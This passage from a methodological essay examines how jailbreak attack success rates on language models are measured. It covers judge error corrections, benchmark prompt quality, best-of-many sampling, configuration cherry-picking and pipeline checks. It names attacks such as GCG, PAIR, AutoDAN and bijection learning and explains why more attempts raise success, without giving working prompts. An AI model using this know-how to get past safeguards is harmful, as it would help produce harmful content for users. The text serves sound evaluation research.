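A simpler correction is to multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of judged successes that are real. In the worked example, this gives 53% × 76/106 = 38%. The result is two points too low because it leaves out the four harmful responses that the judge missed. The efficient estimator adds a term for judged failures to this product.

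In general,

ASR × precision = TPR × true rate.

Multiplying by precision therefore works well only if the judge misses very little. The worked example's judge has a TPR of 95%, so the loss is small. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench with labels from three people each. The published figures imply that 270 of the responses, or 45.3%, were harmful, and that the judges would have given these rates:

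| Judge | TPR | ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 97.4% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The correction brings the classifier's rate within about a point of the truth. The other three judges are general chat models that already gave rates far too low, and the correction lowers them further. Gao acknowledges that precision can't make up for missed successes, but still recommends that every paper report a precision-corrected ASR. It would be better to divide the result by the TPR as well, which restores the missed successes. (Gao did not tune the instructions to the chat models, so better wording might have raised their TPRs.)

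Schwinn and colleagues could correct only for precision in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because they had no labels for attacks the judge marked as failed. Precision also transfers poorly between models, because it depends on the true rate. With the same TPR and FPR, the judge in the worked example has a precision of 72% at a true rate of 40% but only 30% at 10%.

### A correction that gives a negative rate

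The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 shows what can go wrong when the labelled responses differ from the scored ones. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories. To choose the requests, they had the benchmark's judges score 12 models' responses to about 12,000 prompts. In each category, they kept the prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two models and ranked them by how many models responded safely. Two people then chose the final 24 from the top 75.

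Each model received every request in plain form and in versions rewritten using known attacks. The judges flagged 18.65% of the responses under attack, 7.57 points more than for plain requests. The researchers call this difference the "Resilience Gap". The most effective attacks used role-play and templates, with a rate of 35.7%. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger models had lower rates under attack than for plain requests.

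With the judges' FPR of 37.9% and TPR of 83.6% in the labelled set, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the true rate under attack is

(0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) = −42%.

A negative rate is impossible. Ausvet's online calculator *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* describes such results as inconsistent with the assumed error rates. Software that rounds the estimate up to zero would hide the problem and make the models look perfectly safe.

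The mismatch is even larger for some attacks. The judges flagged only 12.0% to 14.9% of responses to attacks based on encoding, direct override or small changes to the text, so the FPR on those responses can't have been much above 15%.

The likely cause is the choice of labelled responses. Maple and colleagues generated all 859 using 15 seed prompts, 10 attacks and 12 models. They don't explain why there are 859 rather than the 1,800 that one response per combination would give. The benchmark used different numbers of prompts and models, and two of its attacks were added too late to appear in the labelled set. The researchers also used this set to refine the attacks, and deliberately favoured judges that missed few harmful responses, a preference that tends to raise the FPR.

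A difference in the share of plain refusals between the labelled set and the benchmark would be enough to explain the discrepancy. Suppose the judges wrongly flag 1% of refusals and 45% of other harmless responses. If refusals make up 16% of the harmless responses in the labelled set, the FPR there is 38%. If refusals make up 80% of the harmless responses in the benchmark, the FPR is 9.8%, and the corrected rate under attack is a plausible 12%. These shares are invented, but they show how the same judges could produce both figures.

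Chance may also have contributed. If the judges' mistakes depended entirely on the seed prompt, the 859 labels would give as much information as 15 independent ones, and the FPR would have a standard error of about 12 points. The true standard error is probably much smaller, since the responses also came from different attacks and models.

The published numbers still allow a rough bound. If the miss rate of 16.4% holds for the benchmark, the true rate under attack is between zero (if the FPR was 18.65%) and 22% (if the FPR was zero). The Resilience Gap is also uncertain. An FPR that is the same with and without attacks cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, but attacks may well raise the FPR by producing stranger responses, and that increase would look like a loss of safety.

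Dividing a model's rate by a reference model's rate doesn't cancel an FPR that the two share. Maple and colleagues grade models by this ratio and argue that doing so partly corrects for errors the models share. But with the worked example's judge, true rates of 10% for the reference model and 30% for another model would be measured as 32% and 46%. The ratio would fall from 3 to 1.4, and the second model's grade would change from "Poor" to "Good".

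The researchers withheld each model's results by category, partly because any margin of error they calculated would include sampling variation but not the judges' mistakes. For the next version, they plan to label a larger set of responses from more models. If they draw this set at random from the benchmark's own responses under attack, they won't need the Rogan–Gladen correction. At a true rate of 12%, 500 such labels would give a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because many responses share a seed prompt.

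## Checking the prompts, the number of attempts and the settings

Even with a perfect judge, a test can give misleading results if its requests are harmless, if it allows one attack more attempts than another, or if the attack program has a bug. These problems normally stay the same in all five runs, so they can shift every result in the same direction without adding to the standard deviation.

### Requests that break no rule

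Some of the "harmful" requests in published tests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues (2024) wrote to compare 17 jailbreak methods. The set has ten requests for each of 16 forbidden uses, taken from the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. Without any attack, the ASR ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and in some categories, such as adult content, it reached 80% to 94%.

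The requests suggest that rates like these don't mean the models are very unsafe. One request about adult content asks for tips on using dating apps, and another asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. On any reasonable reading, the companies' policies don't forbid answering either one.

Chu and colleagues reported an ASR of over 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI prohibited political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in this category with the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that complying with only one of them would clearly break the policy. Complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. In the example responses, Llama 3 refused the one clear violation.

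Much of the trouble comes from how the requests are worded. Eight of the ten ask whether the model can or could do something, such as write policy proposals for a candidate, without naming the candidate or the policies. A natural response is to say yes and ask for details. A judge that counts this as compliance records a successful jailbreak even though the model has produced no campaign material.

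Suppose 30 of the 200 requests in a test are harmless and the target model always answers them. They add 15 percentage points to the ASR in every run and nothing to the standard deviation between runs. If success is defined as a breach of the company's policy, these 15 points are bias. If it is defined only as compliance with the request, the ASR is correct but a poor measure of safety.

Developers also disagree about what is harmful. Beyer and colleagues point out that AdvBench, a widely used set of requests, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. A developer who allows such questions will look less safe than one who doesn't. Beyer and colleagues recommend that shared tests include only content that most, if not all, developers consider harmful.

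Near-duplicate prompts can distort the rate too. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests that earlier researchers had selected to avoid repetition. However, three of the 50 are still requests for help with hacking into a government database, so a weakness on that topic counts three times in every run.

The best check is for two people to read each request alongside the policy, before seeing any responses, and decide whether a full answer would violate the policy. This takes far less work than labelling responses, because a test has only 200 requests no matter how many runs and attempts it uses.

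### The same requests without the attack

The evaluator should also send every request to the target model without the jailbreak, using the same settings and judge. A high success rate on these plain requests is a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be harmless requests, weak safety training or a judge with a high false positive rate.

How the requests were chosen also matters. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues deliberately picked requests that some models answered unsafely. The way to tell these explanations apart is to read the plain requests that succeeded, together with the responses.

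Testing the plain requests also shows how much the attack adds to the success rate. An attack can lower the rate, as it did for three of the larger models in that benchmark. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that a model may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse it whatever it asks for. They advise reading safety scores together with capability scores, because a model that does nothing would get a perfect safety score.

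### How extra attempts raise the rate

Suppose that each response to a request has a probability p of counting as a success, and that the responses are independent. One response fails with probability 1 − p, and K responses all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt, 39.5% with 50 and 98% with 392. The increase comes only from the extra attempts, because the attack is equally effective on each one.

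The ASR is the average of this quantity over the requests, so it depends on how p varies between requests. Imagine two models that both have an ASR of 1% with one attempt. On the first, every request has a 1% chance of success. On the second, one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. With 100 attempts, the first model's ASR rises to 63% and the second's stays at 1%. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these models.

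Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison in which one attack was given far more attempts than the other. Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that changes only the settings that control how the model chooses words. For each request, they generated eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in total. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed only that one. For GCG, the rival attack, they generated a single response to the final attack prompt. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 89% and GCG had 31%, and Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

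Both figures could be accurate, but they measure different things, so correcting for the judge's mistakes would not make them comparable. The first estimates how often the best-looking of 392 responses is a success, and the second estimates how often GCG's final prompt works on the first try. The 89% is a biased estimate only if someone presents it as the success rate of a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the prompts it produces before its final one.

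They then tested how much of the new attack's success came from the settings and how much from the number of attempts. They collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests at each setting. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate of single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature.

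The reason is that a higher temperature made success less likely on many requests but gave others a small chance where they had had almost none. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average. With 49 attempts they don't cancel, because a request that goes from no chance to a 2% chance now succeeds 63% of the time, while one that falls from 60% to 40% still succeeds almost always. (For the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-response rate did rise noticeably with temperature.)

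Repeating a plain request can succeed about as often as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one response judged a success for 83% of them. In the original comparison, the best of the 17 attacks had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. Chu and colleagues had tried each plain request only once, with a success rate of 31%. The two studies used different judges, a temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, and many of the requests are the harmless ones described above, so 83% is a poor estimate of real harm. The result is still a good reason to give plain requests as many attempts as the attack.

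Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence that repetition produces real successes. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one response per request, none of their three judges found any successes. With 100, the keyword rule gave an ASR of 100%, a trained classifier 80%, and a language model with written instructions 50%. One author read the responses and informally estimated about 42%. If that is roughly right, the extra attempts produced many real successes, but the keyword rule counted even more false ones.

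An evaluator should report the ASR at several values of K because the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one attack started behind another and overtook it within 15 attempts.

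Reporting smaller budgets needs no new responses if the evaluator has saved all the verdicts. For a request with c successes among n responses, a formula from tests of code generation, which Feng and colleagues cite, estimates the chance of at least one success in K attempts:

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K responses from n. With two successes in 100 responses and K = 10, the estimate is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99) = 19%. The formula doesn't work if the attack stops at its first success or learns from earlier attempts, as PAIR does.

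Attacks can still use different amounts of computation when the number of responses is equal. Beyer and colleagues note that researchers usually run GCG with a large default number of steps, which makes it look inefficient. It can reach a substantial ASR with far fewer. They recommend comparing attacks at either a fixed budget or a fixed success rate.

### Five runs that agreed on the wrong answer

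It is harder to estimate the ASR for more attempts than the evaluator has run. Feng and colleagues tried to predict the ASR after 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts on each of 159 requests. The simplest method puts each request's observed success rate, p, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where K is the number of attempts. For an attack that randomly alters the letters of a request to GPT-4.1-mini, this predicted an ASR of 77.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points over five runs. The measured ASR was 92.6%, so the prediction was 15.4 points too low, about ten times its standard deviation.

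The error comes from requests that rarely succeed. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of failing all 100 times. The simple method then estimates its chance of success as zero and predicts that it will never succeed, although it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Each of the five runs may miss different requests, but every run misses many of them, so the predictions agree.

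Feng and colleagues' own method assumes that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits its shape to the observed counts. At large budgets the share of requests that have never succeeded then shrinks as a power of the number of attempts, which gives

ASR at N attempts = 1 − (1 − ASR at n attempts) × (n/N)^α.

A higher α, one of the fitted parameters, means that the number of remaining requests falls faster. For the same attack, this method predicted 89.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, which was still 3.2 points below the measured 92.6%. Over 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge, the average error fell from 12.0 points to 1.7. Neither method removes the judge's false positives, because the measured rate also relies on the judge.

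### When false positives accumulate

Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that none of the responses to 200 requests is harmful, but the judge has a 1% chance of marking each response as harmful. With K attempts per request, the expected ASR is q = 1 − 0.99ᴷ, all of which is bias because the true rate is zero. The run-to-run standard deviation is √[q(1 − q)/200].

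| Attempts per request | Expected ASR | Bias | Run-to-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 point | 0.7 points |
| 69 | 50% | 50 points | 3.5 points |
| 500 | 99% | 99 points | 0.6 points |

When the number of attempts rises from 69 to 500, the bias almost doubles while the standard deviation falls by more than four-fifths. With 500 attempts, the judge makes at least one mistake on nearly every request in every run, so the runs differ little. Someone who chose the design with the lowest standard deviation would pick the worst of the three.

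The standard deviation can also be tiny when the ASR is near 50%. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the responses to half the requests and none of the responses to the other half, 500 attempts per request give an ASR of 50% with a standard deviation of about 0.03 percentage points.

An FPR of 1% is much too high for a large attempt budget, even though it would look excellent in a table of judges. Keeping the accumulated false successes below 5% at 500 attempts would require an FPR of about 0.01%, or one mistake in 10,000 harmless responses. To show that a judge was that accurate, people would have to label about 30,000 harmless responses and find no mistakes by the judge.

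Having people read the accepted responses is far easier. Nguyen and colleagues add that an evaluator should validate the judge on the complete procedure, including the selection among many responses, because checking its accuracy on single responses is not enough. If the judged ASR keeps rising with K while the human-checked ASR levels off, most of the later successes are false.

Real attacks show signs of this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* followed several attacks as they progressed and found no clear increase in how harmful people rated the responses. People rated only responses that one judge had accepted, so the ratings don't show whether such responses became more common. But they don't support the idea that responses become more harmful as the search gets longer.

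Beyer and colleagues compared two judges, StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier, on about 5.3 million responses from ten attacks and 25 models. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any response passed. The gap between the judges' ASRs varied a lot, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models. Part of the gap arises because StrongREJECT uses stricter criteria. The comparison had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate, but the choice of judge could change which attack or model looked best.

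### Templates, tokens and response length

Small software details can matter as much as the choice of attack. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench requests under six setups, any of which a careful researcher might have used. The setups varied in the chat template (the markup that separates the user's text from the model's), the filter that removes attack text an ordinary user couldn't enter, the numerical precision and the system prompt.

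| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Meta's template, strict filter, 16-bit precision | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default template instead | 85% |
| Filter from a common GCG program instead | 78% |
| Filter that allows unusual characters instead | 73% |
| 8-bit precision instead | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

The researchers write that 8-bit precision lowered the ASR by 14 points, but their comparison also changes the template. With the same template, the difference is six points. Each rate has a standard error of four or five points as an estimate for new requests, so the smaller differences may not appear with another set of requests. The 30-point fall without a system prompt is too large to be due to chance.

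Which of these rates is correct depends on the claim. An evaluator needs Meta's template to test the model as Meta recommends using it, and a product's own settings to test that product. The evaluator therefore has to state the settings, and readers should be wary of comparing rates from papers that don't report them.

Other differences are mistakes. Llama 2 begins each response with an invisible space token. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps without allowing for this, its ASR was 63%, compared with 91% when they handled the token correctly. Five runs of the faulty version would all have made the model look much safer than it was. Mistakes can also raise the ASR. The researchers found that widely used attack programs often fail to remove control tokens, so some of their successes depend on input that no ordinary user could send. Resending the saved attack prompts as plain text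 through the normal chat interface would reveal this.

An attack may also work better on some models than on others. Many attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin with a standard phrase of agreement. Beyer and colleagues found that the likelihood of such a phrase in response to a harmless request varied widely between models. It was extremely unlikely for several models with extra safety training, probably because their developers had trained them against similar phrases. Such a model may resist this kind of search but still be vulnerable to another kind of attack. R2D2 was trained to withstand GCG but remained vulnerable to PAIR. A low ASR from one attack is therefore weak evidence of safety until a different kind of attack has also failed.

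Studies also set different length limits, some on what the target model writes and others on what the judge reads. HarmBench's developers found that the measured ASR fell as responses got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge errors caused the drop, since adding text to the end of a harmful response seldom makes it harmless. But Beyer and colleagues note that a model can start by agreeing and then refuse. A limit that cuts off the refusal would make the response look like compliance. A short limit could also cut off the harmful part. Beyer and colleagues prefer judging the whole response, because that is closest to what a user would see. If many saved responses stop exactly at the limit, the limit is probably affecting the ASR.

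### The best of 36 configurations

Most attacks have several settings, and researchers often report only the combination that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 configurations of bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target model a letter-substitution code and then sends the request in that code. They generated one response to each of 100 HarmBench requests in each configuration.

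| Target model | Best configuration | Mean of all 36 | At least one success in 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The differences were smaller but still large for PAIR, tested with three prompt templates and one to three rounds of refinement. On Mistral, the best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests and the average across configurations was 39.7%, while at least one template succeeded within three rounds on 88%.

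The researchers propose that every paper report two further numbers. One is (best − mean)/best, which is 0.80 for bijection learning on Mistral and would be zero if all configurations worked equally well. The other, which they call union coverage, is in the last column of the table. They accept that the best rate fairly measures the strongest configuration, but argue that it gives little information about the other configurations or which requests they succeed on.

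The mean depends on which configurations the researchers chose to include. On Qwen, 24 of the 36 never succeeded, and leaving them out would raise the mean from 7.1% to 21.3%. Union coverage amounts to an attempt budget of 36. To show that varying the configuration matters, the researchers would have to compare it with 36 responses from the best configuration, which they didn't do. False positives also accumulate over the 36 attempts, and an FPR of 1% would alone produce a rate of 30%.

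A more serious problem is that Maple, Kumar and Tapwal don't report a baseline success rate for plain requests. One of the two settings is, by their definition, the number of letters that the code leaves unchanged. The best configuration on all three models has this set to 26, which would mean that it doesn't encode the request at all. The 81% on Mistral could then be close to the success rate for plain requests.

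The same name can refer to different success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which any attempt succeeds, while the developers of the GPTFuzzer attack use it for the success rate of the single best attack template. For bijection learning on Mistral, the first definition gives 100% and the second 81%.

### Why rerunning the winner does not undo the selection

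An evaluator might run each of 36 configurations once, pick the best, and then run it five more times to get a mean and standard deviation. The new runs remove some of the luck in the selection, but usually not most of it. A configuration can score highest because of random variation in the first run or because it happens to suit the particular requests in the test, and new runs on the same requests correct only for the random variation.

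Suppose all 36 configurations are equally good on new requests, but their long-run success rates on the 200 test requests vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, because each suits some requests better than others. Each run adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.79 points, as in the worked example. The highest of the 36 first results will then be, on average, about 4.6 points above that configuration's rate on new requests. If the configuration is run five more times on the same 200 requests, its mean will still be about 3.9 points too high, and the standard deviation between runs will again be about 0.79. A researcher couldn't tell from those five results that the configuration is no better than the other 35.

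The evaluator can fix this by choosing the configuration on one set of requests and doing the five runs on another. In their list of counting rules, Chouldechova and colleagues likewise separate the best attack on the requests used to choose it from the best attack on new ones. If the evaluator has only 200 requests, using 100 for each purpose makes the final estimate less precise but removes the bias.

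Luck affects the winning configuration's score most when many configurations perform about equally well. On Mistral, only one other configuration came within ten points of the winner's 81%, so luck probably added little to that score. The evaluator should still report how many configurations they tried. Even a success rate measured on new requests is for a tuned attack, so comparing it with a rival attack at its default settings would favour the tuned one.

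## Changing one part of the pipeline and measuring again

Checks on the judge, the prompts and the settings find only the errors that someone thought to look for. To find others, an evaluator can run the pipeline on cases with known answers, replace one part at a time, and ask another team to rebuild the whole pipeline.

### Cases with known answers

For this test, the evaluator replaces the target model with a short program that returns stored responses, and changes nothing else. If all the stored responses are plain refusals, the ASR should be 0%. If people have verified that all of them are harmful, and each one answers its paired request, the ASR should be 100%. A mixture of 80 such harmful responses and 120 refusals should give exactly 40%.

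Developers of other AI tests use the same method. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents analyse microscope images, the developers ran the correct answers through the scoring program and got about 1 on every task with a stored answer. An empty folder scored 0 on every task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar check of τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. A recorded successful run scored 1, and the same run with one wrong database entry scored 0. But doing nothing passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, because those tasks required no change and no answer.

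According to *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), in a test of converting database programs, an empty submission outscored the real agent on every headline measure published up to then. One measure treated two empty outputs as a perfect match, and the original programs produced no output in 11 of the first 20 cases. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a scoring program that rejected an empty submission in its own validity check and then gave it full marks.

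A keyword judge has the same weakness, because an empty response contains no refusal phrases, so the ASR would be 100% if the server crashed and returned only empty texts. The stored responses should therefore include empty texts, error messages, the request repeated back, and harmful answers to a different request. All of these should count as failures if success means helping with the request. When the attempt budget is above 1, the evaluator can make the last response the only harmful one to check that the pipeline reads every response.

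The handling of failed model calls needs testing too. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a system that rebuilds published attacks, leaves a request out of the ASR if a model call fails. This stops a made-up fallback value from counting as a success, but it shrinks the denominator. If calls fail for 20 of 200 requests and the other 180 produce 105 successes, the ASR is 58.3%, instead of 52.5% with all 200 requests counted.

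Scoring a response whose correct score is known can also reveal a mistake in a formula. One of the judges in Nguyen and colleagues' study uses the StrongREJECT instructions to rate how convincing and how specific a response is, each from 1 to 5. The score is 0 for a refusal and (convincing + specific − 2)/8 otherwise, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues note that the thesis behind their paper left the rescaling out of its equation. Without it, a useless response rated 1 on both scales would average 1, so every response that wasn't a refusal would count as a success. Scoring one such response with the code would have shown whether it rescaled. It probably did, since the published average scores are all multiples of 0.0025, as they would be for 50 scores in eighths.

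Passing these tests doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because all its mistakes may be on borderline responses.

A harder test uses pairs of responses with a known difference. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate the general quality of answers from 1 to 10. Inserting reasoning errors should lower the rating, and it did, by 4.5 points for Qwen3 8B but only 1.1 for Llama 2 7B. Adding words without information shouldn't raise the rating, but two of the three models rated the longer answers about 0.2 points higher. An evaluator can test a jailbreak judge in the same way, by removing the useful part from one copy of a harmful response and adding padding to another.

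### Replacing one part at a time

If the known cases come out right, the evaluator replaces one part of the real pipeline and measures the ASR again. Everything before that part should stay exactly as it was, which means reusing saved material:

| Part replaced | Reuse | Redo |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | Requests, attack prompts, responses, verdicts | The final count |
| Judge | Requests, attack prompts, responses | Verdicts and count |
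| Target model's server or settings | Requests, attack prompts | Responses and everything after |
| Attack program | Requests | Attack prompts and everything after |

Suppose one judge gives an ASR of 53% on a run of 200 requests and another gives 41%. If both scored the same saved responses, the 12-point gap is exact for those responses. As an estimate of the gap on new requests, it has a standard error of about 2.3 points if the first judge also marked as successful every response that the second did. If the judges had instead scored separate runs with different requests, the standard error of the gap would be 5.0 points, and the gap would also reflect differences between the requests and responses.

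Rescoring works less well when the attack used the first judge to decide when to stop. The saved responses end where that judge accepted one, so they don't include what the attack would have produced if it had continued. The evaluator then also has to repeat the search with the new judge.

Even when only the judge changes, human labels are needed to tell which judge is better. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a classifier called Granite flagged 4.4% of responses as unsafe, and HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3% of the same responses. People who didn't know the verdicts agreed with 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. Among the responses they read that both judges had passed, they rated 3% as harmful (95% interval 1% to 9%). If that 3% holds for all the responses that both judges passed, the true rate is around 3.5%, which is closer to Granite's total even though most of Granite's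 flags were wrong.

An evaluator can replace the parts of a language-model judge separately. Mu ran five of the six judging methods on the same language model, so differences between those five came from the methods and not the model. An evaluator can also change the wording of the instructions. Asking the judge again with the same wording doesn't test the wording's effect, because, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, repetition then measures only the randomness in the judge's output.

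The effect of a replacement can depend on the rest of the pipeline. Fang and colleagues ran 30 attacks on ten models with one judge. On GPT-5.1, attacks that try many independent variants had an average ASR of 50.9%, compared with 26.8% for attacks that learn from the model's responses. On GPT-4, the attacks that learn from responses did better, with 71.5% compared with 45.0%. An evaluator who finds a large effect should therefore check it on a second target model. A small effect may be due to chance. If an evaluator tests ten independent replacements that make no real difference, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

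### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues replaced the judge across a whole set of attacks. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with the same 50 requests each time. They evaluated the responses with the keyword rule, a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and a model judge, Qwen3 30B with the StrongREJECT instructions. Averaging over the three target models gives these ASRs:

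| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (fictional scenarios) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (evolutionary search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
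| Examples of compliance | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Plain requests | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attacks rank first under the keyword rule and the classifier but last under the model judge. Chance can't explain this difference, because the keyword rule counted 144 of the 150 request-model pairs as successes and the model judge counted four.

Which judge is stricter depends on the attack. The classifier accepted far more translation attacks than the model judge did, but no DeepInception attacks. On Vicuna, the model judge accepted the persuasion attack on all 50 requests, while the keyword rule accepted it on only 46, so even the keyword rule can reject what another judge counts as a success.

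The table doesn't show which judge is right, because the researchers had no independent labels for the responses. Their reading of Vicuna's responses to the translation attacks is evidence against the classifier, though. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 selected responses as successes, but 31 of the 50 only translated the request back, so at least 21 of the 40 were mere translations.

The table doesn't show which attack is best either. The attacks generated between one and 25 responses per request, and the model judge that ranked the persuasion attack first had also helped write that attack's prompts.

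Replacing the judge also changed how the pipeline chose among several responses. The keyword rule accepted a request if any response passed, the classifier saw only one response that a separate model had picked, and the model judge scored the responses and kept the highest score. Nguyen and colleagues state in the thesis that all three procedures used the same generated responses, but they don't fully specify which ones each judge received. The 93-point gap is therefore a difference between whole judging procedures, not just between verdicts. To isolate the effect of the verdicts, they would have to score every saved response with every judge and apply the same counting rule.

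The researchers then changed the number of attempts for two of the attacks on Vicuna, keeping the model judge:

| Attack | Original protocol | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |
| DeepInception | 32% (one response) | 66% (five responses) |

Rewriting led DeepInception by 32 points under the original protocol and trailed it by 50 under the revised one. Because the two attacks ran separately, a reader can also combine the old result for one with the new result for the other. Cutting only the budget for rewriting reverses the ranking, with rewriting at 16% and DeepInception at 32%. Raising only the budget for DeepInception brings them almost level, with rewriting at 64% and DeepInception at 66%. A reader can't determine why rewriting fell so far, because the revised protocol gave it both fewer starting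 points and fewer responses.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the complete experiment only once. With 50 requests, a single rate has a standard error of up to 7 points, so the results are too imprecise to rank DeepInception against AutoDAN. But if chance affects each request independently, the two leads in the reversal have standard errors of about 9 points, and both leads are more than three times that large.

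### Runs and judges as sources of variance

To compare judges with runs, an evaluator needs results from both. Suppose a second judge scores the saved responses from the five runs of the worked example:

| Run | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| 3 | 53.0% | 41.0% |
| 4 | 54.0% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 52.0% | 40.5% |
| Mean | 53.0% | 41.0% |
| Standard deviation | 0.79 points | 0.79 points |

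Each judge's five results agree closely. The variance can be divided into components, each from one source. The two judges' means are each 6 points from their midpoint of 47%, so the variance between judges is (6² + 6²)/(2 − 1) = 72 squared points. The variance between runs is 0.79² = 0.625. Most of this, 0.56, is variation that the judges share, because some runs produced more responses that both accept. The remaining 0.06 is interaction, meaning that the difference between the judges varies slightly from run to run.

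| Source | Variance (squared points) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 71.99 | 99.1% |
| Run | 0.56 | 0.8% |
| Interaction of judge and run | 0.06 | 0.1% |

Variation between runs therefore accounts for about 1% of the estimated variance. An evaluator who had used only the first judge would have measured only that part.

Comparing the two judges still doesn't give the true rate, because the 12-point gap is only the difference between their biases. Their biases could be 13 and 1 points with a true rate of 40%, 0 and −12 points with a true rate of 53%, or 20 and 8 points with a true rate of 33%. Only human labels could distinguish these cases.

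The example is good evidence that these two judges disagree, but two judges give a very poor estimate of how much judges vary in general. If biases follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between judges starts at 3.8 points and has no useful upper limit, so the example is weak evidence about a third judge's bias.

Real tests can be almost as lopsided. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five language models judged each other's answers in two tests, one of general conversation and one of mental-health support. With one judge and one answer to each of the 80 conversation questions, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in a model's average score, but only about 22% of the variance for a single answer from one of the models, Qwen. The share grows because averaging over 80 questions shrinks the other sources of error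 but leaves the judge's leniency unchanged.

More data can make a confidence interval less reliable. Using votes from Chatbot Arena, Messing found that ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the right value less often as the sample grew. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports that the variance between judges was about 13 times the variance between two runs of the same judge.

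Splitting the variance of the 24 average rates from Nguyen and colleagues' eight attacks in the same way gives about 629 squared points for the judge, 440 for the interaction of judge and attack, and only 36 for the attack. The large interaction means that the judges also rank the attacks in different orders, which they wouldn't do if they differed only in general leniency. Chance accounts for at most 17 of the 440 squared points. The three judging procedures are unusually different from one another, so the shares would probably be less extreme for three good model judges.

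### Generalizability theory

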